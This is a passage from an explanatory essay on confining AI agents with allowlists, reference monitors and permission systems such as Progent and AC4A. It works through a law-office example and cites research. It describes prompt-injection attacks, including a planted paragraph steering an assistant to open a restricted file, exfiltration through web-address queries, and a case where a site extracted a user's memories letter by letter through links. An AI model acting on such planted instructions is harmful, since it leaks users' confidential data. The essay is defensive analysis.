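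The argument doesn't depend on what the model read or how it reasoned, so it covers injections that nobody has thought of yet, and it would hold even for a model that was trying to open D-300 for reasons of its own. But it doesn't show that the list is right. If a clerk adds D-300 by mistake, the document is open to every attacker.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes this kind of arrangement. Its monitor consists of an initial state, a function that decides on each call, and a function that updates the state after each step the agent takes. A tool call can change the monitor's state only through the decision function. With a fixed allowlist, the state never changes. In one example, the state is the set of tools the agent may use, and the monitor removes some of them once the agent has read untrusted material. The argument still holds, because a list that only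 gets shorter can't admit anything new. The example also lets trusted inputs grant tools, in which case the guarantee also depends on those inputs.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer, even if one of them was hostile and could write programs for it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the recommendations of an expert panel chaired by E. Glaser, whom Saltzer and Schroeder credited with the principle behind allowlists. The panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference to data or programs with a list of what the user may do. The panel said that the mechanism must be tamper-proof, that the system must always invoke it, and that it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

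Tamper-proofing corresponds to the premise about control, and constant invocation to the premise about routes. Small size isn't one of the premises, but it lets people verify whether they are true. Anderson used the requirements to explain what was wrong with GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. Most of it ran in a mode that suspended the hardware's checks on memory, so the checks didn't always apply. Even if the whole operating system were counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse.

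The panel didn't think simulated attacks could replace this analysis. Anderson wrote that if a team of testers fails to break into a system, the state of its security is still unknown. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for keeping the mechanism small because somebody has to read its code line by line. Normal use won't reveal an error that opens an unwanted path, since normal users don't try to open what they shouldn't.

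The pseudocode for the law office is short enough for that. But the mechanism also includes the functions it calls, the login system and the part of the archive that looks up keys. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) are unusually explicit about this in *Agenra*. They wrote the core of their monitor in Lean, a language that allows machine-checked proofs about programs. The core checks the stored values behind an agent's handles, so the agent can't submit a private report while claiming to send the public summary. If no rule allows a flow of data, the monitor denies it.

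Even so, Shivakumar and colleagues list several things their users must take on trust. The Python code that translates policies, maps the handles and passes calls along has no such proof. Users must also trust that the tools do only what their declarations say. The monitor can't enforce a requirement that the policy omits. A proof about the core is worth having, but most of the places where a programmer could make a mistake are outside the core.

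*Causality Laundering* (2026) claims that a proxy between a model and its tools has the classical properties of a reference monitor. The proxy runs in a separate process, the agent can't modify its rules, and each layer of the policy can refuse a call on its own. The claim that every call passes through the proxy holds only if the deployment has no other path to the tools, which is a reasonable condition but one the proxy can't enforce. An office that later gave its assistant a second connection to the archive would lose this guarantee, even if the proxy's code stayed the same.

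Anderson also listed the assumptions behind a reference monitor, starting with the correct identification of every user. If a temp sits down at the lawyer's unlocked computer, the check will work as designed but apply the lawyer's permissions to the temp's requests.

### Permissions over whole sets of documents

An allowlist with three entries is easy to write out, but a firm with tens of thousands of documents would prefer a rule such as "all files of this matter". *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a system for such permissions that covers both tools and web pages.

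Each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar has years, which contain months, which contain days. A path through the tree names a set of resources, and a question mark is a wildcard that stands for any value:

```
Year(2026)::Month(June)         everything in June 2026
Year(?)::Month(January)         every January, in all years
Year(2026)::Month(?)::Day(15)   the 15th of each month in 2026
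```

A permission combines one of these sets with an action, such as read, write or create. Permission for a month includes all its days. The law office could use a tree of clients, matters and documents. Read permission for `Client(12)::Matter(3)` would then cover D-101, D-102 and D-107, plus anything a secretary later files under that matter.

When an agent makes a call, AC4A first needs to know what the call would touch. A *permission function*, which the application's developer writes, takes the tool's name and the actual arguments and returns the permissions that the call needs. AC4A then subtracts what the user has granted:

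```
for each action that the call needs:
    remaining = the resources needed for that action
    for each granted permission for that action:
        remaining = the part of remaining that this permission doesn't cover
    if remaining is not empty:
        refuse
allow
```

In Sharma and Grossman's example, a user grants an agent read permission for June 2026. AC4A subtracts the granted permission from the permission each call needs, and allows the call if nothing is left. When the agent asks when the user is free in June, the call needs read permission for June, so nothing is left and AC4A allows it. When the agent asks about July, read permission for July is left, so AC4A refuses. AC4A also refuses an attempt to add an event on 29 June, because that call needs create permission and the user has granted only read permission.

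The subtraction is more useful when a call needs several things at once. Suppose the agent asks for all events from 1 June to 31 July, and the user has granted June and July separately. Neither permission covers the whole request, but subtracting June leaves July, and subtracting July leaves nothing, so the call goes through. If the user had granted only June, the remainder would be July. AC4A shows the remainder on a dashboard, so the user can see what the agent lacked.

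Each application also supplies its own subtraction function, which must never drop a resource that the permission doesn't cover. Sharma and Grossman instead write that the method is sound as long as the function never returns resources outside what the call originally needed. That condition is too loose, because a function that always returned nothing would meet it, and AC4A would then allow every call. They also say that the method stays sound if the function rounds coverage up, but rounding a permission for 1–20 June up to the whole month would let the agent read the entries for 25 June.

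Their own example fits this stricter condition. If a call needs three tags and the user has granted one, the function may return the other two or, to be cautious, all three. Returning all three can cause an unnecessary refusal but never improper access.

The permission function is just as important, and AC4A can't independently verify it. If the function returns January for a call that reads until the middle of February, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit. The paper's sample function for a calendar shows how easily this could happen. It chooses the action by looking for words such as "create" or "update" in the tool's name, and defaults to "read" if it finds none. A tool named delete_event would therefore need only read permission.

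On web pages, AC4A hides elements that the agent has no permission to see, using a configuration file that lists which elements show which resources. Any element the file doesn't mention stays visible, so the file works as a denylist. Sharma and Grossman do this because a page can have thousands of elements, most of which are headings, logos and navigation. But if the calendar's designers change the page so that the file's entry for the event grid no longer matches, the agent will see the grid even without permission.

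The evidence for AC4A comes from two case studies, a game and a flight booking, in which Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand. The case studies show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how many errors developers would make in writing permission functions for a large application. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these mappings the system's main practical limitation.

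### Where the check can stand

A request for D-300 goes from the model to the harness, then to a tool, then to the archive's database, and the text comes back the same way. Code can block access at several of these points.

| Enforcement point | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Search filter using the user's permissions | Titles and excerpts of other clients' files in search results | A direct request for a guessed number |
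| Check at the call | Use of the tool to open a document outside the matter | Routes that don't use the tool |
| Limited credentials and row-level database security | Access to records outside the user's rights, through any tool | Files of the user's other matters |
| Operating-system sandbox | Commands and programs that read files outside a permitted area | Documents from a service that the sandbox lets programs contact |
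| Network filter | Connections to hosts that aren't on a list | Requests for the wrong document from a permitted host |
| Filter on returned text | Restricted text that the filter recognises | Restricted text that it doesn't recognise |

A search filter should apply the permissions before the search engine ranks the documents. Suppose a lawyer runs a search, and the engine picks the ten best matches from the whole archive and then removes eight that belong to other clients. She gets only two results, although her own matter may contain more matches. The short list of results also suggests that other clients have files on the same subject.

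The check made when the model calls a tool can run in the harness or inside the tool. Uppala's proxy stood between the agent and the tool server, while Quarkslab put its check in the tool. A check inside the tool protects the archive from every assistant that uses the tool, including any that another department sets up later. A check in the harness covers only that harness, but it can more easily take account of what the lawyer is doing in the current session.

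In the office's original set-up, the harness fetched documents with its own credentials, which opened the whole archive. If it used credentials limited to the lawyer's rights instead, the archive would refuse D-300 even if the programmer had forgotten the check. Row-level security has a similar effect inside a database. The administrator writes a rule about which rows each user may read, and the database applies it to every query, whichever tool sent it. This works only if the tool connects as an ordinary user. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, administrators with full rights bypass such rules, and table owners do too by default.

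These controls close more routes than a check on one tool, but they normally have less information about the task. If the lawyer is working for eight clients, the database will let her read the files of all eight. A paragraph planted in D-102 could then lead the model to request a document from another of her matters, and the database would allow it. The harness, however, has a record of which matter she selected this morning. The office therefore has good reason to use both, with the database enforcing the lawyer's rights and the harness enforcing the limits of the current task. It could also issue separate credentials for each matter, but it would then have a great many to manage.

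A check on tool calls works less well for an assistant that can run commands. A call to open_document has its target in a field, but a command can start a script that opens files not listed in the command. *Tether* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of earlier monitors for agents, which assume structured calls with explicit targets. Tether uses system calls, the requests every program must make to have the operating system open a file or a connection. It infers actions such as reading, copying and uploading from these calls and applies its policy to those actions.

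*Kairos* (2026) places its monitor in the host computer's input/output layer, where it runs on every event in both directions. The paper argues that a monitor that can only answer yes or no must either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. Permission often depends on where data came from, which the monitor can only estimate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. Kairos therefore holds back some effects and validates them before they become final.

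This argument is good for actions such as sending an email. It is weaker against a fixed list of documents, because D-300 is either on the list or not. For reading files, a simpler sandbox may be enough. The office can run the assistant's commands in an environment that contains only copies of the matter's files. However widely a script searches, it will not find D-300, provided that the environment has no connection to the archive.

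A network filter controls that connection, along with all the others. It can prevent a program from contacting an unknown host, which also makes exfiltration harder. But the assistant needs the archive's host for its ordinary work, and a filter that goes only by the host can't separate a request for D-107 from a request for D-300. (Limits on individual web addresses raise problems of their own.)

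A filter on returned text acts last, after the archive has read the document. It searches the text for a marker of restricted content and removes or replaces what it finds. When the security lab Irregular tested such a filter in November 2026, agents with few safeguards obtained the marked data in 107 of 120 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data*. The law office could still use such a filter as an alarm, but to protect D-300, the code has to refuse the request before the archive reads the document.

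## Who writes the list, and can it grow during a task?

The law office's check refuses everything that isn't on the list, so the list has to include every document the assistant will need. Often nobody knows in advance which documents those will be. Suppose D-102, the letter from the opposing party, refers to a guarantee that the client signed in 2019. The guarantee is D-088, which the office filed under the client's earlier matter. A good assistant would read the guarantee before summarising the letter, but the list contains only D-101, D-102 and D-107.

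The office could let the assistant ask for additions to the list. But the paragraph planted in D-102 asks for D-300, and the assistant's request for that document would come about in the same way as its request for D-088. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, call it a fundamental challenge to distinguish legitimate requests for more access from hostile ones, because both arrive through the same channel.

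### Four sources for a list

An administrator can fix the list in advance, such as "all files of the selected matter". This list is easy to inspect, and no letter can change it. But it leaves out D-088, and somebody has to revise it when the work changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar drawback of sandboxes for Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, because each new capability needs configuring. The list is also too broad for many requests. An assistant that only has to summarise correspondence doesn't need D-101, which records the lowest settlement the client would accept.

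If the assistant inherits the lawyer's permissions, it can open D-088 without asking, and it cannot open any document that she couldn't. But, as with database permissions, it can also open her other clients' files, such as the contract D-210. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, observe that agents have this kind of access by default and can call any of the user's tools at any time, even when an attacker may be steering them.

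A list derived from the lawyer's request can be much tighter. If she asks for a summary of the correspondence, a model can list only the letters, which leaves out D-101 and D-210. Her requests are also a safer basis for a list than the opposing party's letters, because that party can't normally write them. CaMeL, another defence, derives the agent's whole plan from the request. But she can't mention the guarantee in her request if she hasn't read the letter yet. And if she types "do whatever D-102 requires", the model has to draft a list that either is too short to be useful or allows almost anything.

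Approval lets a short list grow. The harness asks the lawyer about D-088, she agrees, and the assistant continues. If she is in court, it has to wait. If she has already agreed to thirty requests that morning, she may agree to D-210 too. (On the web, a harness can also build a list from search results.)

### How Progent changes its list

Progent starts with a list derived from the user's request and extends it by approval. It runs between an agent and its tools, and checks every tool call against a policy. Each rule in the policy names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. For the law office, a simplified policy could be:

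```
allow  open_document  when { id in ["D-102", "D-107"] }
allow  send_email     when { to == "lawyer@office.example" }
```

Progent applies any forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks a call that matches none of them. By default, the agent receives an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can try something else. A rule can instead end the run or let the user decide on the call.

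Writing such a policy by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts it. The model writes the first draft from the tool definitions and the user's request, without seeing any documents. After each tool call, it decides whether the policy might need changing, still without seeing the result. If so, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy, and any text planted in the result can then influence the model.

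Progent therefore compares each new draft, P′, with the current policy, P:

```
A(P) = the set of all tool calls that P allows

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)    narrowing: Progent applies P′ automatically
A(P′) ⊈ A(P)    expansion: P′ needs approval
```

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares the two policies. For each tool, it looks for arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If it finds any, the change is an expansion. Replacing D-107 with D-300 is therefore an expansion, even though the list stays the same length.

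Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow. Shi and colleagues call this *monotonic confinement*. It holds even if an attacker controls everything the drafting model writes, because the solver compares only the rules.

### From P1 to P4

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The agent has to read the email before it can identify those actions.

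| Policy | New information | Calls allowed | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The user's request | Searching for an email with that sender and subject | The model drafts it from the request |
| P2 | Alice's email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Also reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion, after approval |
| P3 | The user's Slack name is "alice" | The same, but Slack messages only to "alice" | Narrowing, automatically |
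| P4 | One of 20 recent emails contains a planted request to forward the inbox to an outsider | The same as P3 | No change |

P4 can equal P3 for two reasons. The drafting model may recognise the planted request and propose nothing, or it may fall for the request and propose a rule for sending emails. The solver classifies that rule as an expansion, and the approver refuses it. In either case, if the agent then tries to forward the inbox, Progent finds no matching rule and blocks the call. The agent gets the error message, goes back to its task and posts the summary.

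The solver does not detect attacks. It treats the legitimate step from P1 to P2 the same way as a planted request to send emails, since both add permissions. The approver has to tell them apart, although both start with a request in an email for something new.

A careless approval can also make later narrowing dangerous. P2 doesn't restrict who can receive Slack messages. If the Slack lookup had returned planted text, the drafting model could have been led to restrict messages to the attacker alone, and Progent would have applied the change automatically because it narrowed the policy. The guarantee would still hold, because P2 already allowed messages to the attacker. In the law office, an approver should agree to "open D-088" but not to "open any document".

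### What the benchmark results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work with email, calendars and files. *ActGuard* (2026), a paper on another defence, reports that AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. In the security cases, a tool result contains planted instructions, and the benchmark records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates.

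GPT-4o ran the agents and drafted the policies. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time with no defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On ASB, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues report that the agents still completed about as many of the users' tasks. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, which a limit on tool calls isn't meant to stop.

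These results come from a setting in which Progent approved every expansion automatically. On AgentDojo, they also compared other settings:

| Setting | Treatment of changes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | No policy | 39.9% |
| Updates off | The first policy stays in force | 2.5% |
| Automatic refusal | Only narrowings take effect | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Automatic approval | All changes take effect | 1.0% |
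| Manual approval | A careful reviewer checks the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Automatic approval removes the guarantee, because the drafting model can then add any permission. Shi and colleagues used it as a worst case, representing a user who agrees to everything. The 1.0% result therefore measures how well GPT-4o drafts policies, including when it has read planted text. The first draft accounted for 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points by which attack success fell. The 0% result for manual approval assumes a reviewer who never allows unrestricted payments and always rejects a malicious address.

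In the AgentDojo set-up, Shi and colleagues always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools so that agents could gather information freely. For a limit on documents, this matters more than any of these rates, which therefore mainly measure how well Progent prevents harmful actions such as payments and emails. If the law office treated open_document as one of these tools, the assistant could open D-300 under every setting in the table. To prevent this, the office would have to treat open_document as sensitive, and the assistant would then need approval much more often.

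Policy expansions would probably be much more common in an archive full of cross-references than on AgentDojo, where they made up only 6% of policy updates and a user would rarely have to decide anything. Agents in that test didn't need approval to read, and AgentDojo's tasks seldom require anything unexpected. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need dynamic planning, in which the agent discovers necessary steps along the way.

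*AgentDyn* also introduces a benchmark of the same name, whose 60 ordinary tasks contain more of these discoveries, including legitimate instructions from third parties. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested Progent on it. Without a defence or an attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks (28) and Gemini 2.5 Flash 36.7% (22). With Progent, each completed less than 7%, or at most four tasks. Different approval settings or broader standing rules might recover some of the lost tasks. But Progent's good task success on AgentDojo doesn't carry over to every kind of work, and the law office needs help with work that involves following up references.

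### When the first policy is wrong

The solver compares each new policy with the previous one, so it cannot check the first one this way. If the drafting model reads "summarise the correspondence" and allows every document in the archive, Progent will enforce that policy. Security also depends on which model drafts the policy. Attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 5% with every model that Shi and colleagues tried, but only the best reached 1%.

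Most of the failures on ASB came from attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues think that even a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they used this knowledge to write rules by hand, attack success fell to 0%. The law office has a similar advantage because its archive already records which client each document belongs to, so a model doesn't need to guess this from a title.

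### Attackers who know about the defence

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look too good, because whoever wrote the attacks didn't know about the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of twelve defences that relied on training, prompting or detecting suspicious text. Most of them had reported almost no successful attacks. When researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

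Progent's check is harder to defeat, because rewording an attack doesn't change how the solver compares two policies. An attacker can still target the drafting model. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks with automatic approval, including planted text that addressed the drafting model directly and an automated search for effective wordings. Attack success rose only slightly.

Narisetty and colleagues independently tested Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. The rate was even lower, 2.6%, for an attack they had adapted to Progent by hand, which may mean the adapted attack was a poor one. They describe their result as one small data point from a weak model and a single template, and they didn't try stronger methods that optimise the attack text using the model's internals. *AutoDojo* also found its generated attacks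 relatively ineffective against Progent on AgentDyn, but the agent completed hardly any tasks there, which makes it easier to keep safe.

### What an approval is worth

Progent's guarantee depends on someone refusing expansions that shouldn't be allowed. The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

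Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

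Progent rarely needs a person's approval, which should reduce fatigue, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. An office could use a model as the approver instead. Anthropic's evidence suggests it might catch far more dangerous commands than a person would, but the guarantee would then depend on a model's judgement, which attackers can try to manipulate.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but this proves little by itself because most of the commands are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge or because they want the work done differently. It may still be worth showing the lawyer one list of proposed documents at the start instead of interrupting her for each one.

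Prompts also fail when they don't make clear what the user would be allowing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative, for example showing a command but not its effect on files. "Open D-210?" has the same fault. The lawyer would have a reason to refuse if the prompt instead read "Open a contract belonging to another client, because a letter from the opposing party mentions it?"

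*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that only 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said there was no way to go through them all. Some people avoid the requests by writing broad rules. Anthropic found that almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

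The office can limit the damage by putting some documents beyond the reach of any approval. Progent supports *generic policies* for this, which people write by hand and which stay fixed during a task. Shi and colleagues claim that the combined policy can never allow more than the generic one. That doesn't follow from their algorithm, which consults the task's policy whenever no generic rule matches. A generic rule that allows the matter's files would therefore not stop the task's policy from adding D-300. The office needs a forbid rule:

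```
forbid  open_document  when { not (id in client_files) }
```

Here client_files is the list of this client's documents that the lawyer may open. The assistant can start with the letters and ask for D-088, but no approval can add D-210 or D-300.

### Policies that stay fixed

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe FORGE, a system that enforces rules somebody has fixed before the run. They don't derive rules from each request, because nothing guarantees that the rules a model drafts will match what the user wanted. The fixed rules can still depend on what has happened so far, because FORGE records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. For example, a rule can block an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a secret one may have influenced the email.

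They compared several policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Each of the five rounds included 97 ordinary tasks and 949 runs under attack. In the conditions below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| List of tools that a model picks from the request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
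| FORGE, rules on where each action and its arguments came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The strict rules prohibit consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted content, which blocks much ordinary work. The simple list of tools prevented most of the attacks and reduced task completion by about half as much as FORGE's more flexible rules did. Progent's 1.0% isn't directly comparable with these rates, because Shi and colleagues started from a much higher baseline.

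*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAgent, which also uses fixed rules but allows any action that no rule matches. SEAgent gives tools, agents and databases permanent labels for properties such as sensitivity and trustworthiness, and its rules block dangerous flows between them. Ji and colleagues report that attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.14% to 0%. They measured task success on other benchmarks, so they don't report how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the agent could still complete.

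SEAgent's main rule against planted instructions covers tools that write or execute, but not tools that read. In the law office, it could stop D-102 from triggering an email but not from leading the assistant to open D-300, so the office would have to add its own rule for that. SEAgent can also refer an action to the user, who may choose "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent rule that takes priority in future decisions. If the lawyer approves the wrong request in Progent, the permission lasts until the end of the task, but choosing that option in SEAgent would extend the mistake to every later task.

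## Can an agent be confined to web addresses that it was given or that a search returned?

Suppose the law office gives its assistant a web search and a tool that fetches web pages, to look up statutes and judgments. The office could again list what the assistant may open. But opening a web page, unlike opening D-107 in the office's own archive, sends a request to a computer that somebody else owns, and that request can carry information out of the office.

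### A request is also a message

A web address names a host and usually has a path, a query or both:

```
https://weather.example/forecast?city=leeds
        host           path     query
```

To fetch this page, a program has to send the path and the query to weather.example, so the site's owner learns that somebody asked about Leeds. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly record the addresses people request. The query can contain any text, including the settlement figure from D-101, and the site receives that text even if it returns nothing useful. The paragraph planted in D-102 could therefore tell the model to write the figure into an address on the opposing party's site and fetch it. The lawyer might never notice, because an assistant can fetch addresses in the background to show an image or preview a link.

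A tool restricted to reading can still leak information. The blogger dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie* that Claude's fetch tool can only make GET requests, the kind a browser uses to read a page, but that the path of a GET request still sends information to the server.

### A rule in the prompt compared with a rule in the network

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a web page can cause such a leak. They built an agent on the small model qwen2.5:7b, placed sensitive data in its context, and always asked it to summarise a page. They hid instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text, and delivered the page either directly or through redirects. The instructions told the model either to send the data in one request or to split it across four. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

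Requests reached the researchers' collection server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%) and in none of 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so checking only the answer would have missed the leak.

Lan and colleagues then tested defences against one version of the attack, in which the instructions were in the body of the page and the data was sent in a single request. They ran each condition 30 times.

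| Defence | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| System prompt that forbids following instructions from web content | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 0% |
| Filter on suspicious addresses | 0% |
| Filter on words such as "password" in the address | 0% |
| Filter on random-looking values in the address | 0% |

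The prompt defences helped somewhat, though the difference between 66.7% and 56.7% is only three runs. With the allowlist in place, the model still tried to send the data in all 30 runs, and the code blocked every attempt. As with Uppala's proxy, the blocking follows from the set-up, because the attacker's domain wasn't on the list.

The other zeros in the table are less convincing. The filter on suspicious addresses, which Lan and colleagues call redirect detection, looks for numeric addresses, certain domain endings and words such as "collect" in the path. It probably caught the test attack because of the word "collect", which an attacker could change. With the word filter, the model tried to send the data in only 23.3% of runs, and with the filter on random-looking values it never tried. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such values when a filter is monitoring them, but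 the filters they describe act on finished requests, and they describe no way for the model to know about them. The drop in attempts is therefore unexplained.

The filter on random-looking values also ignores any value of ten characters or fewer, so it would let through the researchers' example of a split attack, in which each request carries four characters. They didn't test the defences against split attacks. They also report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26.3% of split runs and within the first three requests in 15.8%, but by their definition the second figure can't be lower than the first.

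The study's limits affect the 88.1% figure more than the case for the allowlist. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because the planted instructions were simple, but they also acknowledge that the set-up favoured the attacker, with a minimal system prompt and the secret in plain view. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Training in the instruction hierarchy should make models less vulnerable, and results from one small model can't show which effect is larger.

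### What a domain list matches

A domain list permits or forbids whole sites by name, and tools differ in what an entry covers. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for example.com also covers docs.example.com, while an entry for docs.example.com covers only that subdomain. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, has a similar rule for its agent tools and also allows entries with a leading dot, so that .example.com covers the subdomains but not example.com itself. Docker's rules also keep example.com from matching badexample.com, which a program would wrongly accept if it checked only that the name ended in example.com.

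The office should be careful with hosting services that give every customer a subdomain. Because an entry also covers subdomains, listing such a service would permit the pages of all its customers, and one of them could be an attacker.

Anthropic's fetch tool compares only the domain, so an entry that includes a path, such as example.com/blog, never matches. On an allowlist, such an entry makes the tool refuse pages that the developer meant to allow, but on a denylist it blocks nothing and there is no sign of a mistake. An earlier version of the tool's documentation listed paths as supported, so denylists written at that time are worth checking for them.

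The same edition warns about look-alike characters. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a", so two different domains can both appear to read amazon.com. Code that compares characters can tell them apart, so an allowlist containing only the real domain will exclude the imitation. A denylist is weaker here, because an imitation of a forbidden domain isn't on it. But someone could copy the imitation into an allowlist by mistake. Two programs may also convert unusual characters differently, which is the canonical form problem again. Anthropic advises developers to use only ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and symbols, where possible, and to audit their lists for suspicious characters.

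Redirects can get around a correct list, because a site can answer a request by sending the program to another address, and many programs follow automatically. OpenAI points out that if a check looks only at the first domain, an attacker can sometimes route a request through a trusted site to one of their own. The harness should therefore check each new address before contacting it. An unofficial description of Claude Code's tools, brewpirate's *network web tools*, reports that when a redirect leads to a different host, the fetch tool returns the new address to the model instead of following it. The model then has to make a new request. Docker's tool drops its custom headers when a redirect leads to another host, which protects any passwords or keys in them but not the data in the address.

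Another reason OpenAI didn't rely on domain lists in ChatGPT is that people visit far more than the best-known sites. A strict list would produce frequent warnings, which can train users to click through without thinking. This argument is weaker for a law office whose assistant needs only a few sites with statutes and judgments. Even with a short list, an attacker may compromise a permitted site or find a way to send data through it.

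### Refusing addresses that the model composes

Anthropic's web fetch tool also applies a provenance rule, which depends on where an address came from. The model may request only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so it can't write the settlement figure into a new one. According to Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the newest documentation of the tool, which is in Chinese, these sources count:

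- messages from the user
- results from client tools, which the developer's own code runs
- results from earlier web searches and web fetches

The tool does not fetch an address that appears only in the model's own output, in the system prompt, or in results from Anthropic's other server tools, such as code execution. If the model requests one, the tool returns an error. A developer who lists useful addresses in the system prompt therefore has to repeat them in a user message.

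This rule blocks the simplest form of the attack whatever the model decides, because an address built to include the settlement figure has never appeared in a permitted source. The attacks that Lan and colleagues studied also required the model to insert the secret into an address, so such a rule should have stopped them, although the researchers didn't test one.

The permitted addresses include more than those the user supplies. When Anthropic released the tool in September 2025, the software developer Willison (2025) was interested in limiting it to addresses from the user's prompts, and regretted that the actual rule wasn't quite that strict. In the law office, open_document is a client tool, so by default every address in the opposing party's letter becomes permitted as soon as the assistant reads the letter. If the lawyer pastes the letter into the conversation, the addresses count as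 ones she supplied.

A client tool can let the model open addresses that it composed itself. If the office adds a tool that runs programs, the model can write a program that prints such an address and receive it back as a tool result. Anthropic acknowledges that addresses returned this way are permitted by default, including those in error messages that quote the model's text.

The url_sources parameter lets developers switch off any of the three sources or limit which tool results count. An "except" filter excludes results from the tools it names, while an "only" filter excludes results from all other tools. Results from any tool the office adds later count automatically under "except" but not under "only".

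The fetch tool also rejects addresses that seem to contain a password or an API key, unless the credential appears in the system prompt or in the text of a user's message. This check has to recognise a secret by its appearance, so it does not protect a settlement figure, which looks like any other number.

### A site that supplied its own permitted addresses

In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could use the provenance rule against Claude's users. According to Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Claude's chat assistant could access memories of earlier conversations, and its fetch tool accepted links found in pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site whose pages linked to further pages, one for each letter, and persuaded the assistant to spell out information about the user by following those links. dyb describes the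 site as a fake coffee shop's website. The site showed the misleading text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetcher, which made the attack harder to spot.

Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Each link carried one letter, and the sequence of requests in the site's log spelled out the answers.

The tool had applied its rule correctly, since each link had appeared in a page it had fetched. The fault was in the rule: every fetched page automatically expanded the permitted set, so the site's owner could add addresses to it. Progent, by contrast, requires approval for additions to its policy.

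Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* also reports. It then stopped the chat assistant's fetch tool from following links in the pages it fetches. This also hinders honest research. If a court's website links to the full text of a judgment, the assistant can no longer follow the link and has to find the judgment through a search or ask the user for the address.

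The newest documentation for developers still counts earlier fetch results as a permitted source by default. An office that builds its own assistant with this tool should therefore not assume that it has the repair Anthropic made in its chat product. To accept only addresses from the user and from web searches, the office would set:

```
"url_sources": {
  "client_tool_results": { "type": "none" },
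  "server_tool_results": {
    "type": "only",
    "tools": [{ "type": "tool_reference", "name": "web_search" }]
  }
}
```

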